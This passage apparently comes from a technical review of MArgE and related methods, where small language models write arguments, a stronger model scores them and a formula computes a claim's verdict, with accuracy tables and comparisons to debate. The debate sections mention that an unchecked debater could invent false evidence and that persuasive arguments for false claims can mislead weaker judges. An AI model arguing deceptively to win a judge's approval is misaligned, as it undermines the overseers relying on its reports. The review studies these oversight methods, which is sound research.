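| Almost uncertain | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Uncertain | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Under the formula, a claim that starts at 0.5 counts as true if its combined support at least equals its combined attack. With one layer of arguments, this is the same as giving each argument a weight of −log₂(1 − *v*) and comparing the supporters' total with the attackers' total. MArgE is then a weighted vote in which a "moderately certain" argument has one vote. A "certain" argument has more weight than two "quite certain" ones but less than three. An exact tie, such as one supporter and one attacker with the same label, leaves the claim at 0.5, which MArgE counts as true and Freedman and colleagues' method counts as false.

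### Where the scores come from

The verdict can depend heavily on how the arguments are scored. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared asking the model directly for a rating with three more elaborate techniques. In these, the model writes ten versions of an argument, and the technique infers the model's confidence from how well they agree. Across 36 combinations of model, claim set and tree design, direct ratings were either best or not significantly worse than the best. In one combination, Gemma 2 on StrategyClaim, one of the elaborate techniques was 19 points less accurate than direct ratings. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination only once, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large on 500 claims.

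Direct ratings are also noisy. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3-8B rate paraphrases of the same argument on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance averaged 0.013, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11.

They also trained Qwen to score arguments, using the formula to trace errors in the verdict back to the scores behind them. On a set of true, false and uncertain claims, with the same arguments throughout, accuracy rose from 58.5% with untrained ratings to 67.7% with the best trained scorer. Training Qwen to write better arguments, without training the ratings, added only 0.6 points. This suggests that an ensemble could do without an outside scorer if one of its members were trained to score. However, the best scorer was trained on arguments written by GPT-5, and a version trained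 in the same way on Qwen's own arguments reached only 58.8%, so the stronger model still contributed.

### Repeated arguments

Different models often write the same argument, and under simple union the formula counts every copy. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has an attacker of 0.80 and a supporter of 0.65. It ends at 0.425 and is judged false. If all three models write that supporter, the combined support rises to 1 − 0.35³ = 0.957, and the claim ends at 0.58 and is judged true. The repetition changes the verdict without making the case for the claim any stronger. A misconception that all three models share can also enter the tree three times.

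Ng and colleagues therefore tested a second method, called semantic merging. A small language model converts each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two arguments is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is close to 1 when they mean nearly the same thing. The method fuses two arguments from different trees if their similarity exceeds a set threshold, but Ng and colleagues do not give its value. GPT-4o mini then scores the fused argument once. In the example, the three copies become one supporting argument with a score of 0.65, and the claim's final score is again 0.425.

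In *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), several models discuss a topic, and the system filters their arguments instead of fusing them. It keeps a new argument only if its embedding differs enough from those already in the tree. Jin, Kim and colleagues warn that without the filter, near-copies push the combined strength of a side towards its maximum, and further arguments then make little difference.

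Fusing works well for exact duplicates but less well for arguments that only partly overlap. *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues) discusses an online debate about immortality. One person argued that nobody has lived to 150, so we should not expect to without dramatic medical discoveries. Another argued that everyone in history has died and that few people are alive by comparison, so immortality looks increasingly unlikely. A third objected that a possibility approaching zero is still not zero. This objection answers the second argument but not clearly the first. If a program fused the two arguments, the objection would weaken both.

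When attackers overlap, Amgoud and colleagues propose counting the shared part once and the rest in full. *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, by Amgoud and David, describes how to do this by adjusting the strengths of similar attackers before combining them. In MArgE, this double counting can arise only at depth 2, because at depth 1 the arguments have no attackers of their own.

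Semantic merging also discards some useful information, because when three models arrive at the same argument for different reasons, their agreement is some evidence that it is sound. A sentence and its negation can also have similar embeddings, so a merging rule should check that both arguments are on the same side. But semantic merging lowered MArgE's accuracy by less than a point on average.

### When the scorer also rates the claim

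Ng and colleagues ran MArgE in two settings. In one, the claim starts with a base score of 0.5, so only the arguments decide the verdict. In the other, GPT-4o mini, the stronger model, sets the base score by rating the claim with one of five labels from "true" to "false". The small models' arguments then raise or lower that score.

The formula shows how hard they have to push. A claim that starts at *b*, below 0.5, reaches 0.5 when the net support *d* satisfies *b* + (1 − *b*)*d* = 0.5, so

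*d* = (0.5 − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

For a firm "false", *b* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. For "probably false", *b* is 0.25 and *d* is one third. By the same reasoning, a net attack just above 0.47 overturns "true", and one just above one third overturns "probably true".

The last two columns below show the earlier claim with supporters at 0.80 and 0.65. The attacker is at 0.35 in the first of these columns and 0.50 in the second.

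| GPT-4o mini's label for the claim | Starting score | Net support or attack needed to overturn it | Final score, attacker at 0.35 | Final score, attacker at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Probably true | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Uncertain | 0.50 | – | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Probably false | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| False | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

With the attacker at 0.35, the arguments overturn even a firm "false". At 0.50, the net support is 0.43, which is enough to overturn "probably false" but not "false".

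If all the arguments are on one side, a single "moderately certain" one can overturn a firm label. Opposing arguments make this much harder, because the combined strength of the supporting arguments can never exceed 1. If GPT-4o mini labels a claim "false" and the arguments against the claim have a combined strength above 0.53, no number of supporting arguments can overturn the label. A single "quite certain" argument against the claim exceeds this limit. For "probably false", the limit is two thirds, which a single "almost certain" argument against the claim exceeds.

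GPT-4o mini also assigns those labels to the arguments. If it judges a claim to be false, it will probably give the supporting arguments low scores, so its judgment can affect the verdict twice. The accuracy of this setting therefore shows only whether the small models add anything to GPT-4o mini, not whether they could replace it.

The quadratic energy model is a different formula that gives the arguments more influence. It adds up the scores on each side without a ceiling, so enough supporters can always overturn a firm "false". When Ng and colleagues tried it on TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim, accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points when GPT-4o mini set the claim's starting score, but hardly changed when the claim started at 0.5. One possible explanation is that the sum of many argument scores outweighed GPT-4o mini's rating, and that this rating was usually more accurate. Counting how often the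 arguments rightly and wrongly overturned GPT-4o mini's label would test this directly.

### What a justifiable verdict means

Ng and colleagues call MArgE's verdicts justifiable, meaning that a person can trace them to stated reasons. A model that reasons in ordinary text before answering may give reasons that had little to do with its answer. MArgE calculates its verdict from the arguments and their scores, so anyone with the tree can recompute it. In one example, about Americans going to college, GPT-4o mini reasoned step by step, hedged, and wrongly answered "false". The merged tree gave the claim a score of 0.837, and a reader can see that two made-up arguments scored only 0.05, so they had little influence.

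A user can also dispute a particular step. In a StrategyClaim example from Freedman and colleagues, their method wrongly judged a claim false because of an attacking argument rated 0.9. If a user notices the argument's faulty reasoning and lowers its score to 0.5, the verdict changes to true. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) offers the single-model method as an interactive system.

Freedman and colleagues proved that, under DF-QuAD, adding an argument that favors the claim or raising the score of an existing one cannot lower the claim's strength. However, the verdict may not change. If GPT-4o mini has called a claim "false" and an argument against it is rated "quite certain", a user can add supporting arguments indefinitely without changing the verdict. The user would have to weaken the opposing argument or change the claim's own score.

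*ARGORA* removes arguments one at a time and does the same kind of recalculation to find which ones a decision depends on. In the worked example that ended at 0.79, removing the stronger supporter lowers the claim's score to 0.65. Removing either of the other two arguments leaves the score above 0.65, so the verdict does not depend on any one argument.

All of this concerns how the system reached its verdict, which Jin and colleagues distinguish from whether the verdict is true. The small models write their arguments without retrieved evidence, and GPT-4o mini scores them without it too. For the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, a model might write that hard coughing keeps blood flowing to the brain until help arrives. If GPT-4o mini has learned the same misconception, it may score the argument at 0.80, and the formula will turn the false argument into a false verdict. Freedman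 and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that their arguments also lack retrieved evidence, and they leave that to future work.

The scores also come without reasons. Ng and colleagues instruct GPT-4o mini not to explain the label it gives an argument, so a reader can see that an argument scored 0.80 but not why. When GPT-4o mini also rates the claim, accuracy is about 13 points higher on average. However, that rating is often the most influential number in the tree, and the arguments below it, which other models wrote, do not explain it.

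## Results on truthfulness, strategy and medical claims

Ng and colleagues tested MArgE on 500 claims from each of the three sets, with the small models compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They tried out designs on 200 other claims from each set, then ran each version three times on the test claims and averaged the results.

Models answering alone received two prompts, one asking for "true" or "false" at once and the other for step-by-step reasoning, and the table gives the higher score. Mistral and Phi therefore score slightly higher on some datasets here than in the earlier table, which used only step-by-step answers. The rows for merged arguments show the better of the two tree depths, which is depth 1 when the claim starts at 0.5 and depth 2 when GPT-4o mini rates it.

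| | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 71.0% | 65.2% | 56.4% |
| Mistral | 70.2% | 60.4% | 55.4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 65.6% | 61.2% | 60.2% |
| Majority vote of the three | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| Merged arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Merged arguments, GPT-4o mini rates the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

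### The small models without GPT-4o mini's rating of the claim

The three small models could not replace GPT-4o mini on any of the sets. Their majority vote trailed it by 7.8, 15.2 and 19.0 points. When their arguments were merged under a claim fixed at 0.5, they trailed by 8.7, 9.9 and 18.0 points, even though GPT-4o mini had scored every argument. Sampling error cannot explain these deficits, because the 95% interval on the difference at these accuracies is at most 6 or 7 points either way, and it is that wide only if the two methods never err on the same claim.

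Merging arguments beat the plain vote by 5.3 points on StrategyClaim and 1.0 on MedClaim, but lost to it by 0.9 on TruthfulClaim. StrategyClaim may suit the method because its claims depend on several facts, and one model can supply a fact that the others missed. On the common misconceptions in TruthfulClaim, the plain vote worked about as well, and it needs no outside scorer.

The vote still beats its best member only on TruthfulClaim, and with Phi's better prompt it trails its best member on MedClaim by 3.2 points instead of 0.6. The win on TruthfulClaim also depended on the prompt. When the models answered without reasoning, the vote scored 68.2% on that set, compared with 70.2% for Mistral alone, and it also lost to its best member on the other two sets.

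Merged arguments with the claim fixed at 0.5 beat the ensemble's best member by 0.5 points on TruthfulClaim and 4.3 on StrategyClaim, but lost by 2.2 on MedClaim. The StrategyClaim gain is the ensemble's largest in this comparison, but it could be due to chance. If MArgE and Llama differed in correctness on 150 of the 500 claims, which is plausible at these accuracies, the confidence interval would extend about 4.8 points either way and include zero.

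GPT-4o mini's scoring may also account for some of that lead, since Llama had no such help when it answered alone. Ng and colleagues report that MArgE beat the earlier single-model method in every configuration, but in that method the small models scored their own arguments. With the claim fixed at 0.5, MArgE's best results were about 3, 8 and 5 points above the best single-model ones. A better scorer alone can produce differences of that size. When Wadhwa and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B score a single small model's arguments in place of the small model itself, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 11.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral across the three sets. A fair test would compare MArgE with GPT-4o mini scoring one small model's arguments, but Ng and colleagues don't report one.

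### Adding the small models' arguments to GPT-4o mini

When GPT-4o mini also rated the claim, the combination beat GPT-4o mini alone by 3.5 points on TruthfulClaim and 1.0 on StrategyClaim, but lost to it by 2.7 on MedClaim. Ng and colleagues describe the two gains as beating the scorer without directly prompting it for an answer. That description is hard to accept, because they prompt GPT-4o mini to think step by step and then choose a label from "true" to "false", so the combination starts from something very close to GPT-4o mini's own verdict.

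The gain on StrategyClaim is five claims out of 500, or 1 point. Even in the most favorable case, where the arguments corrected five verdicts in a single run and spoiled none, a split that one-sided would occur by chance 1 time in 16, which misses the usual standard of 1 in 20. The gain is slightly smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.1 points, and it shrinks to 0.3 points at depth 1.

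The gain on TruthfulClaim is more credible. It amounts to 17 or 18 of the 500 claims, and it would be statistically significant in a paired test on a single run if MArgE and GPT-4o mini differed in correctness on fewer than about 80 claims. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on about 148. The true number is probably much lower because GPT-4o mini influences both verdicts, but Ng and colleagues do not publish it. On MedClaim, the 2.7-point loss would be significant if the two differed on fewer than about 48 claims, and the 4.5-point loss at depth 1 if they differed on fewer than about 130.

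Ng and colleagues also chose the better of two merging rules after seeing the test results, which can inflate a score. Simple union, which keeps every argument, matched or beat semantic merging in all 12 combinations of claim set, depth and scoring method, so choosing it in advance would have given the same figures.

The choice of prompt for GPT-4o mini matters more. The table shows its scores with step-by-step reasoning. Without it, GPT-4o mini scored 79.6%, 77.0% and 73.6%. The combination scored 4.1 and 3.4 points higher than the first two figures and only 0.3 points lower than the third. On StrategyClaim, step-by-step reasoning added 2.4 points to GPT-4o mini's score, and the three small models and their arguments added another 1.0.

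### What each design choice changed

The table below gives the average change in accuracy from each choice. The first four rows cover all three claim sets. The other rows are averages of single runs on TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim with semantic merging, calculated from the accuracies that Ng and colleagues report.

| Change to MArgE | Average effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini rates the claim, instead of a fixed 0.5 | +13.3 points |
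| Semantic merging instead of simple union | −0.8 |
| Depth 2 instead of 1, claim fixed at 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Depth 2 instead of 1, claim rated | +0.9 |
| Extra links between arguments, TruthfulClaim | −0.1 |
| Extra links between arguments, StrategyClaim | −1.8 |
| Quadratic energy formula, claim fixed at 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Quadratic energy formula, claim rated | −5.0 |

Rating the claim had by far the largest effect of any choice, with average gains of 14.0 points on TruthfulClaim, 11.3 on StrategyClaim and 14.7 on MedClaim. MArgE's best results thus depend much more on GPT-4o mini's rating of the claim than on how the method arranges the arguments.

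Semantic merging of repeated arguments did not raise accuracy on any dataset. Average accuracy fell, but by too little to show that merging did harm.

A second layer of arguments helped when GPT-4o mini rated the claim and hurt otherwise. Ng and colleagues suggest that deeper trees add instability when nothing anchors the claim's score. The second layer also requires a lot of extra input for what it gains. In versions with two small models, GPT-4o mini processed about 3,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per claim at depth 1 and about 12,400 at depth 2. Much of this input is repeated because each argument goes to GPT-4o mini in its own prompt. Ng and colleagues estimate that scoring several arguments in one prompt would cut the input by 70%, possibly with a mild loss of accuracy.

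Llama added the extra links in a further step, by searching the merged tree for arguments that support or attack one another. A tree built from the top down can miss such links, for example when an argument from Phi rebuts one from Mistral. The step lowered accuracy on StrategyClaim in all four configurations, by 0.6 to 2.8 points, and had mixed effects on TruthfulClaim. Either Llama often misjudged the links or the links didn't matter much, and the accuracy figures don't show which.

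### Merging the trees or voting over them

Merging itself helped, scoring higher than a majority vote in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.4 points. For the vote, Ng and colleagues evaluated each of the three models' trees separately, with the same arguments and scoring, and took the majority verdict. Merging's advantage ranged from 1.0 to 3.4 points with the claim fixed at 0.5 and from 1.4 to 6.4 points with the claim rated. The largest margin was on MedClaim at depth 2, where merging scored 73.3% and the vote 66.9%.

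One possible reason is that merging keeps one-sided trees from overriding GPT-4o mini's rating. Suppose GPT-4o mini rates a claim "false", so it starts at 0.05. Llama and Mistral each write one supporting argument that scores 0.65, and Phi writes one attacking argument with the same score. Llama's tree alone raises the claim to 0.67, as does Mistral's, so the vote is "true" by two to one. In the merged tree, the combined support is 0.88 and the attack is 0.65, so the claim ends at 0.27 and the verdict remains "false". This should help most on medical claims, where GPT-4o mini is far more accurate than the small models, and merging did gain most there.

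The number of models mattered less. These are the results at depth 2 when GPT-4o mini rates the claim:

| Models writing arguments | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Mistral | 80.6% | 80.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama and Phi | 81.6% | 79.8% | 72.2% |
| Mistral and Phi | 82.4% | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| All three | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

The trio beat the best pair by 1.3 points on TruthfulClaim, 0.4 on StrategyClaim and 1.1 on MedClaim. At depth 1, the trio led only on TruthfulClaim, and the best pair led by 0.1 points on StrategyClaim and 0.3 on MedClaim. The pairs' accuracies appear to come from single runs, since each corresponds to a whole number of claims out of 500. Differences of about a point therefore mean little.

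Phi made the clearest difference. Adding it to Llama and Mistral raised accuracy on MedClaim by 4.5 points, although it has only about half as many parameters as either. Phi was the best of the three on medical claims when answering alone. Its instruction to treat partly false claims as false may also have contributed to the gain.

### GPT-4o mini with its own arguments

The 3.5-point gain on TruthfulClaim could come from combining different models, or from making GPT-4o mini consider arguments before reaching a verdict, regardless of which model wrote them. Ng and colleagues did not run the control needed to separate these explanations, in which GPT-4o mini would also write the arguments.

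The nearest substitute comes from studies of the single-model method by overlapping teams at Imperial College London. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write and rate its own arguments on 500 claims from each set. The table compares their results with MArgE's, using the better depth in each case.

| | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4o mini rates the claim* | | | |
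| Its own arguments | 82.2% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| The three small models' arguments | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |
| *Claim starts at 0.5* | | | |
| Its own arguments | 76.4% | 69.0% | 64.4% |
| The three small models' arguments | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |

When the claim was rated, GPT-4o mini alone came within 1.5 points of MArgE on TruthfulClaim. MArgE led by 6.2 points on StrategyClaim, which seems to be stronger evidence for the ensemble, but GPT-4o mini's own accuracy on that dataset varied between the studies, probably because of the prompts. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored 79.4% in Ng and colleagues' experiment and 75% in the 2024 study by Freedman and colleagues.

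Comparing each method with GPT-4o mini's best ordinary answer from the same study removes some of that difference. In Freedman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini's own arguments raised its accuracy by about 2 points on TruthfulClaim (79% to 81%), but lowered it by about 2 points on StrategyClaim (77% to 75%) and 3 on MedClaim (74% to 71%). The corresponding changes for MArgE were +3.5, +1.0 and −2.7 points. The small models might therefore have added roughly 1.5 points on TruthfulClaim and 3 on StrategyClaim, but almost nothing on MedClaim.

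Even those remaining differences may not come from using different models, because MArgE also collects more arguments than the single-model method, lets the models choose which side to argue, and uses different scoring prompts.

Ng and colleagues also don't report how accurate GPT-4o mini's rating of the claim is before any arguments are added. They compare MArgE with GPT-4o mini's true-or-false answers, but the tree starts from a five-label rating that GPT-4o mini gives in response to a different prompt. If that rating were already right on 82% of TruthfulClaim, the arguments would have added less than 2 points. The ratings already exist, so calculating their accuracy would take no new experiment. Having GPT-4o mini write as many as nine arguments under MArgE's prompts would then test whether the small models are needed. Having one small model write all nine would test whether it matters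 that the small models come from different developers.

A judge's own arguments do not always improve its accuracy. Wadhwa and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write arguments for and against each claim, then used the same model as judge to weigh them against each other. Accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower than with the model's best ordinary answers on all three sets.

### Why accuracy fell on medical claims

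MArgE did worse than GPT-4o mini on MedClaim. Ng and colleagues suggest this may be because much of the medical knowledge in the tree comes from the small models, which are not specialized in medicine, but they did not test this explanation.

Some of their results fit the explanation. The small models scored between 55% and 60% on MedClaim by themselves, and the pair that left out Phi, the strongest of these models on this set, did worst. The model that writes the arguments also clearly matters when they alone decide the verdict. With the claim fixed at 0.5, GPT-4o mini's own arguments reached 64.4% and the small models' reached 58.0%.

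But weak knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini also lost about 3 points when it wrote the arguments itself. In the 2024 study by Freedman and colleagues, the larger GPT-4o also lost accuracy on MedClaim, falling from 85% when it answered directly to 83% with its own arguments at depth 1 and 80% at depth 2. A model that answers correctly 85% of the time presumably knows enough to write relevant arguments.

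The loss may arise before any argument is added to the tree. Freedman and colleagues also asked each model for a percentage confidence in the claim, without arguments, and counted anything above 50% as "true". On MedClaim this lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 74% to 71%, and adding its arguments left accuracy at 71%. GPT-4o scored 82% with the confidence rating alone. On these figures, asking for a rating instead of a plain verdict accounts for the entire loss in GPT-4o mini and most or all of it in GPT-4o at depth 1. The same may not hold for MArgE, which uses worded labels instead of percentages, but measuring the accuracy of its ratings alone would show whether it does.

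The format of the arguments could also be a handicap on MedClaim, where the right diagnosis is often the one that fits all of a patient's history, symptoms and test results. Each argument is a single sentence of under 30 words, which is enough to state that one finding supports a diagnosis but leaves little room to explain why the rival diagnoses fit less well. This might explain why GPT-4o mini's own arguments, with the claim fixed at 0.5, fell so far short of its ordinary answers, but that is a guess that nobody has tested by allowing longer arguments.

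On medical claims, GPT-4o's direct answers scored 85%, nearly 12 points above the best version of MArgE. A stronger single model was therefore the better choice for checking these claims in 2024.

### Newer models

Ng and colleagues posted their paper in August 2025 and had not revised it by January 2026. Their experiment used models from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it with current ones. The closest recent work uses a single model to write all the arguments.

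Freedman and colleagues' 2026 study of trained scorers used true and false claims from StrategyClaim. Qwen scored 63.5% when it answered directly, 5 points more than when its verdict came from its own arguments and untrained ratings. Giving every argument the same rating lowered the result by another 3 points. The best trained scorer reached 67.7%, beating both Qwen's direct answers and those of a Qwen model trained to answer directly, which scored 65.9%.

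*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and Wikipedia discussions. The single-model argument method, with the claim fixed at 0.5, scored 65.7% at depth 1 and 64.6% at depth 2, while DeepSeek's direct answers scored 74.4%. Arguments alone again did worse than direct answers, although these questions were about which side prevailed rather than whether a statement is a fact.

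Han and colleagues then built a version closer to MArgE, in which DeepSeek writes arguments from the viewpoint of each person in the debate and Perplexity's Decider sets the claim's starting score. This version reached 78.4%, compared with 77.0% for the Decider alone. Fixing the starting score at 0.5 lowered the result to 74.7%, and using DeepSeek's own rating gave 75.3%. The starting score mattered here too, but much less than in MArgE, where it made a difference of 13 points.

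They also counted how often the arguments corrected or spoiled the Decider's verdict, which Ng and colleagues did not do for GPT-4o mini. On the roughly 1,270 questions where the Decider was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. On the remaining 900 or so, the overall gain implies that the arguments corrected about 39 more verdicts than they spoiled, an improvement of around 4 points. If the same holds for factual claims, a system could accept the stronger model's confident verdicts and collect arguments from the small models only when the stronger model is unsure, which would also avoid most of the cost.

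## Tests in which a stronger judge reads weaker models' arguments

MArgE's best version did slightly better than GPT-4o mini alone on two of the three claim sets. Wadhwa and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on the same sets with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Llama was less accurate on all three when it judged smaller models' arguments than when it answered alone. Other researchers have had models debate in front of a judge or with one another, and those results are mixed too.

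### Contests between arguments

In ART (Adaptive Reasoning Trees), a method by Wadhwa and colleagues, a single model writes the arguments for and against a claim, one of each in the simplest version. Llama 70B rates each argument from 0 to 1, then compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and picks the stronger or declares a tie. Wadhwa and colleagues added these comparisons because a judge that rates arguments one at a time may not apply the same scale to each.

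A Bradley-Terry model uses the wins to assign each argument a strength. One argument's chance of beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so an argument with a strength of 0.6 would have a 75% chance of beating one with a strength of 0.2.

ART averages this strength with the argument's rating and puts the result into the DF-QuAD formula. Suppose both arguments are rated 0.7 and the supporting one wins their only contest. The winner then gets a Bradley-Terry strength of 1 and the loser gets 0, so the averages are 0.85 and 0.35. A claim that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.75 and counts as true.

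When each side has only one argument, the winning argument almost always decides the verdict, and the ratings matter mainly in a tie. The simplest version of ART therefore amounts to asking Llama 70B which of two arguments is stronger.

### Llama 70B was more accurate alone

The first figure in each cell of the table below is the model's accuracy when it answers alone, using the better of two prompts. The second is the accuracy when the model writes one argument for each side and Llama 70B judges them, using the better of two ART settings (with and without the ratings). Mixtral is a larger model from Mistral.

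| Model writing the arguments | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 68.0% → 67.0% | 67.0% → 62.6% | 57.9% → 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4% → 75.6% | 73.6% → 71.4% | 64.6% → 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6% → 69.2% | 59.4% → 70.0% | 51.4% → 57.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.6% → 78.0% | 68.4% → 70.2% | 58.7% → 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.6% → 80.6% | 82.4% → 75.8% | 76.0% → 69.0% |

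Llama 70B alone scored 83.6%, 82.4% and 76.0%. The best results with a smaller model's arguments were 78.0%, 71.4% and 65.3%, which are 5.6, 11.0 and 10.7 points lower. Someone who can already run Llama 70B would get better results by asking it directly.

More than half of each loss remained when Llama 70B wrote the arguments itself, so the smaller models' weaker knowledge can explain only the rest. The format seems to be the larger problem. Llama 70B may be able to identify a false claim, but in ART it judges only which argument is stronger, so a well-written argument for a false claim can win.

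The smaller models did gain from the arrangement. ART beat their answers to a plain true-or-false question in 11 of 12 cases, and their better ordinary answers in 7. But these gains depended on the stronger judge, because ART beat their better ordinary answers in only 1 of 12 cases when the smaller models judged their own arguments.

### More arguments and more trees

Doubling the number of arguments on each side helped a little. The best results with a smaller model's arguments rose to 79.4% on TruthfulClaim, 72.2% on StrategyClaim and 65.7% on MedClaim, all still below Llama 70B's results alone.

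Adding a second layer of arguments made ART much worse, with accuracies between 50% and 63% across all models and sets. The same kind of tree without the contests scored between 53% and 76%. One possible reason is that contests in the lower layer can overturn a good decision in the upper one. In the earlier example, the supporting argument led by 0.85 to 0.35. If the argument attacking it and the argument backing its rival both win their contests, the strengths become about 0.43 and 0.68, and the verdict flips to false. If the lower contests were coin tosses, this would happen a quarter of the time, and an accuracy of 75.8% would fall to about 63%. With Llama 70B's own arguments on StrategyClaim, accuracy actually fell from 75.8% to 58.2%.

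Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a "multi-tree ensemble" in an appendix, averaging the final scores of two trees. Both trees come from the same model, so this does not test whether different models can correct one another. With Llama 70B judging smaller models' arguments, two trees were more accurate than a single tree in 5 of 12 cases, but about 0.9 points less accurate on average. Wadhwa and colleagues concluded that the second tree was seldom worth doubling the number of model calls.

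### Debates in front of a judge

In a debate, each side can respond to the other, so a judge might find it easier to spot a bad argument. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) developed the version of debate that Ng and colleagues later used as a baseline for MArgE, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model argued for opposing answers to a question about a short story. Both could read and quote the story, and a program checked their quotations. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate.

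Debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76% and human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. When only one model argued, sometimes for the wrong answer, model judges were right 54% of the time and humans 78%. The gains from debate came from debaters who had information that the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues warn that without checked quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right.

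Ng and colleagues reversed this setup by having small models debate in front of a judge that usually had more knowledge than they did. Two of the three open-weight models debated each claim for three rounds, and GPT-4o mini gave the verdict. In each debate, one model defended the correct verdict and the other opposed it. The table shows results averaged over debates in which the defender spoke first and those in which it spoke second.

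| Defends the correct verdict | Opposes it | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Mistral | 78.4% | 70.1% | 64.6% |
| Mistral | Llama | 72.2% | 69.2% | 59.7% |
| Llama | Phi | 83.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Phi | Llama | 63.9% | 60.4% | 52.3% |
| Mistral | Phi | 82.4% | 75.1% | 60.6% |
| Phi | Mistral | 63.9% | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| *Average of all debates* | | 74.0% | 68.9% | 60.7% |
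| *GPT-4o mini alone* | | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |

Accuracy on TruthfulClaim ranged from 59.4% to 84.2% across the individual arrangements, with both extremes coming from debates between Llama and Phi. GPT-4o mini scored highest when Llama defended the correct verdict and Phi spoke first, and lowest when Phi defended the correct verdict and spoke first. Phi seems to be a poor debater even on medical claims, where it was the best of the three models when answering alone.

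The 84.2% result is better than GPT-4o mini alone, but a user couldn't get it on purpose, because giving the correct side to the better debater requires already knowing the correct verdict. The average of all the debates is a fairer estimate of what a user could expect, and it is 6, 11 and 15 points below GPT-4o mini alone.

The order of speaking also affected accuracy. On TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini was more accurate in all 12 comparisons when the defender of the correct verdict spoke second, by 5 to 6 points on average. On MedClaim, it was more accurate in all six comparisons when the defender spoke first, by about 4 points. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by having both sides write at the same time and judging each debate twice, with the order swapped.

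MArgE was much steadier. When GPT-4o mini rated the claim, accuracy on TruthfulClaim varied by only 2 points between pairs of models.

It also sent far more input to the commercial model. The table gives the average number of tokens per claim for two open-weight models and GPT-4o mini.

| | GPT-4o mini, input | GPT-4o mini, output | Open-weight models, input | Open-weight models, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
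| Debate | 490 | 237 | 1,749 | 285 |
| MArgE, depth 1 | 3,830 | 100 | 589 | 182 |
| MArgE, depth 2 | 12,449 | 325 | 2,019 | 708 |

If scoring several arguments per prompt saves the estimated 70%, MArgE at depth 1 would use about 2,000 tokens in total, compared with about 2,800 for a debate. But GPT-4o mini would still read more than twice as much as in a debate.

### What the judge needs from a critic

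Debaters can sometimes help a judge that sees the same material they do. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and argue for its solution. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

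Adding the critic improved the judge by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, the judge checked the work less often when it had a critic, and adding the critic made no clear difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But if the pattern holds for factual claims, Llama, Mistral and Phi should be of little use to GPT-4o mini, particularly on MedClaim, where they score 16 to 21 points lower than it does.

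Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in these experiments. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so asking a second model for a single critique would save compute.

Stronger debaters do not always help either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 scientific and technical subjects, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of three other commercial models changed by about 3 points or less.

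Small models did worst as judges. All three open-weight models became less accurate after reading the debates, and Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Small models therefore seem poor at judging arguments as well as supplying them. Human judges, who knew little about the subjects, improved from 41.3% to 57.6%.

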